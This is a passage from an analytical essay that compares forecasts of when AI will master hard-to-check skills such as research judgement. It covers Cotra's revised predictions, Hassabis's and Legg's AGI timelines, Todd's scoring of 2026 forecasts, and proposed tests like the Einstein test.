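Kwa believes any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. His formula has no wall, since enough computation can bring f as close to 100% as you like, but whether there is one is the point in dispute. Someone who thinks current methods can't produce good judgement about research problems would cap f. Kwa assumes people's work speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f), so a cap of 90% would limit the speedup to tenfold, and 99% automation would never arrive, whatever the other parameters were.

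The *AI 2027* team makes the opposite assumption. Their curve for coding approaches an upper limit of 105%, so in their model AI can do every coding task at some finite level of ability. They think it unrealistic that people would always be better at some important part of programming, and for programming they are probably right. But their model doesn't show whether hard-to-check skills level off, because they had to assume an answer before they could calculate a date.

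### Cotra's revisions

Ajeya Cotra has changed her forecasts several times since her 2020 report on biological anchors. In 2022 she moved her median for transformative AI to about 2040, partly because she had come to find training with short feedback horizons more plausible. More recently she has made yearly predictions, and for 2025 she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark but greatly underestimated revenue.

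In January 2026, Cotra predicted on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, responded in March with *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, on the same blog. She wrote that Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's collection that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and that she now expected horizons of over 100 hours by December.

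That miss concerned software tasks. Cotra also explained why software horizons might soon grow faster. A one-hour bug fix is hard to divide between people, but a project that takes months usually consists of smaller tasks. If agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, a group of them might handle projects of any size, with some managing and others doing the pieces. She doubts this will work completely, because dividing a six-month project so neatly that nobody needs to understand the whole could take two months.

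Despite that correction, she kept her estimate of a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2026, because models still seemed worse than people at "research judgment" and "creativity".

Cotra had also predicted ten specific achievements for 2026, five that she thought about 80% likely and five about 20% likely. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her assessment of them on 13 August:

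| | About 80% likely | By August | About 20% likely | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Playing games** | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at a complex new card game | Not done |
| **Logistics** | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| **Video** | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done, but possible by December |
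| **Game design** | Make a passable two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour one | Not done |
| **Mathematics** | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. On the journal paper milestone, AI agents had found more than a dozen publishable proofs and counterexamples, but several people told her that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. Models had learned to find results that a proof checker can score before they learned to write explanations, which a reader has to judge.

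Planning a wedding presents a different obstacle. A couple can easily say whether the wedding went well, but planning it takes months of dealing with real people, and nobody can rerun it a thousand times, which is the difficulty Patel described. Cotra blames agents' poor reliability and judgement. In a footnote, she adds that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Her figure of 30% to 50% may therefore overstate how far ahead of expectations AI is on vaguer work.

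### Named forecasts and their reasons

In December 2025, Shane Legg gave a 50% chance that by 2028 there would be minimal AGI, which only has to do what people typically can. CNA reports that he was still "comfortable" with that forecast in September 2026. According to The Decoder, he expects full AGI, which could also produce new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years after minimal AGI. Most of the hard-to-check work would come in those extra years.

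Demis Hassabis has shortened his forecast much more. In December 2025 he thought AGI was five to ten years away. In February 2026 he said five to eight years, according to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026), and in May he suggested about 2030. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that later that year he said two to three years. This forecast is bolder than Legg's because Hassabis's definition of AGI includes the highest human creativity.

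Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to progress with agents. It also reports that he uses urgent language partly to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, so his dates may not be purely forecasts. He has said that AGI will need the planning ability of systems like AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, combined with the scale of today's large models, so he is not predicting that scaling alone will be enough.

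Other company leaders give early dates for something less demanding. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he was "70 to 80% there" and expected that within a couple of years AGI would be able to do almost any intellectual task on a computer, though unevenly. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said AGI had already arrived, but his example was an agent that builds a briefly popular app. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026). So someone can think AGI is here and still agree with sceptics about work that requires a good long-term strategy.

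In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects models to become superhuman within a few years at programming the huge clusters of chips that train AI. He also thinks it reasonable that AI will automate pretraining research in two to three years, at least the choice of architecture and data for the current kind of model. Much of this work has exact measures, such as training speed per chip or the cost of an answer. But he doesn't expect the resulting models to be dramatically different in nature, and he allows that they may have no economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding.

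Lambert suspects that researchers who expect AI to surpass them at their own jobs are extrapolating from its rapid gains in engineering. In the NanoGPT speedrun, agents mostly adjusted settings, which fits his view. OpenAI's report that Codex contributed to some pretraining ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra counts somewhat against it. If AI starts supplying the main ideas behind new models, engineering and research won't be as separate as he expects.

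Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop neural networks, made a mistake like the one Lambert describes when he predicted in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists within about five years. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he said he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans and never talked to people. Around 100 AI systems are now approved for reading scans, but radiologists do much else. Hinton's other explanation is that cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans. The case shows how badly a forecast can go wrong when it treats one checkable task as a whole job. It doesn't show how much of a radiologist's work AI still can't do, because the demand for more scans may also have kept radiologists employed.

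Patel expects the next breakthrough to be AI that learns on the job. He says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies use 30% to 50% of their computation to run models for users and learn almost nothing from it, although models could learn from real work what an organization needs and which mistakes they tend to make. He argues that a model has to compress these lessons into its parameters, as people do when they learn, because keeping them all in working memory would require more memory with every user. If he is right, the scarce feedback from hard-to-check work would become more useful, and the answer to the title question would depend on whether we count such learning as a current method.

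The clearest prediction on the other side comes from Gary Marcus (2026), who says in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* that there will be no AGI this decade. He accepts Hassabis's definition of AGI, so the two disagree about what will happen. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) argue that general intelligence means coping flexibly with new situations, and that success on benchmarks is poor evidence of it because benchmarks are often familiar or possible to game.

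Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* (March 2026), Marcus treated a remark by Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a sign that insiders were losing faith. But in the passage Marcus quotes, Altman only bets that there is a much better architecture to find, which doesn't imply that progress with the present one will stop. By November, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus was emphasizing money. He argued that even if reliability improves, it may not improve fast enough to justify trillions of dollars of investment. If investors agreed, scaling could stop for lack of funds even if it still worked.

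Two other prominent doubters are the AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever. LeCun said before leaving Meta that scaling language models won't produce human-level AI. Transformer quotes Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the "age of scaling" ran from 2020 to 2025 and that the field has returned to an age of research.

### What the forecasting record measures

Sceptics have done badly on the questions that people can score so far. In October 2026 Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress in AI. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting world events, were the furthest off. AI experts did better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but someone who expected what they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

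Todd also scored five formal forecasts of his own:

| Question | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 12% | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Annualized revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

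The first three questions are about tasks that a computer can score, and both forecasts that missed Todd's range of likely values were on these questions. The other two measure use and money. None of the five is about whether experts would trust AI's judgement on a difficult decision.

Revenue is the best indirect evidence in the list, since customers also pay for work that is hard to check. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. But part of the money comes from programming, which is easier to check. According to AI Futures Project, Anthropic's coding tool alone was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year by February. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

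The *AI 2027* team's review of its own scenario shows a similar contrast. Overall, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Revenue is ahead. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The speedup of AI research, which is closer to the disputed skills, has progressed much more slowly. The team says this is partly because it has lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

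Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI solved one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and Marcus had called a similar prediction by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, "pure fantasy".

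Part of Todd's mistake was to expect a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and having new insights. This error should make people less sure that practice on exam questions can't lead to original work. But a computer can check a proof whether or not people already know the answer, so the error provides little evidence about originality in fields without such a check.

The claim that almost everyone was too pessimistic also depends on which forecasts one counts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median predictions for that year's benchmarks were mostly good. On FrontierMath, for example, forecasters expected 40% and the result was 40.7%. Their one large miss was on Cybench, a test of computer-security skills, where their prediction was 20 points too low. Todd's ranking of forecasters may not last. The Forecasting Research Institute's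 *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts in an earlier tournament were almost equally accurate on short-term questions.

People can score a forecast within 18 months only if its question has a quick, undisputed answer, and models most easily learn tasks with quick, undisputed results. The sceptics' failed forecasts are therefore good evidence against a general slowdown, but weaker evidence against a plateau in strategy or choosing research problems, where almost nobody has made forecasts that we can score.

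### Tests for the disputed skills

Hassabis's Einstein test tries to measure one of these skills by checking whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The test is demanding because general relativity took more than solving a problem that someone else had stated. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) argues that the Navier–Stokes solution doesn't pass because the problem it solved had already been stated. The article also reports Elon Musk's objection that the test defines superintelligence rather than AGI, since hardly any person could pass it. The objection is fair if AGI means matching a typical person, but not under Hassabis's definition.

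In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind predicts that language models would fail to come up with Einstein's assumptions. He thinks a model could derive the consequences of those assumptions if someone supplied them. But there was too little experimental data to infer the assumptions from patterns, and they can't be deduced because they are the starting point. Einstein had to invent them, and Zahavy argues that language models have no mechanism for doing that. He suggests giving language models access to models of the physical world in which to try out ideas.

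The cutoff year makes the test easier than it sounds. In 1907, Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, so the model's training data would already include one of the most important jumps. A cutoff of 1906 would test Zahavy's claim better. The researchers would also have to avoid hinting at the answer in their prompts.

If a model trained only on text from before 1911 failed to produce an original theory, the failure would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from that period than companies use to train current models, so the model might fail because it had too little training data, not because its training method can't produce original theories. Researchers could check this by giving it ordinary physics problems from the period. They could also repeat the test with many discoveries and cutoff dates, so that one lucky success would matter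 less.

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a forecast that would test Patel's idea much sooner: an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work, without an upgrade to the underlying model. If the agent initially fails 20% of the time, about 200 tasks before the month and 200 after it would be enough to detect a fall to 10%. Customers could judge the results, so the tasks wouldn't need a computer to score them. But customers would have to be able to judge them within the month, which rules out tasks like a five-year strategy.
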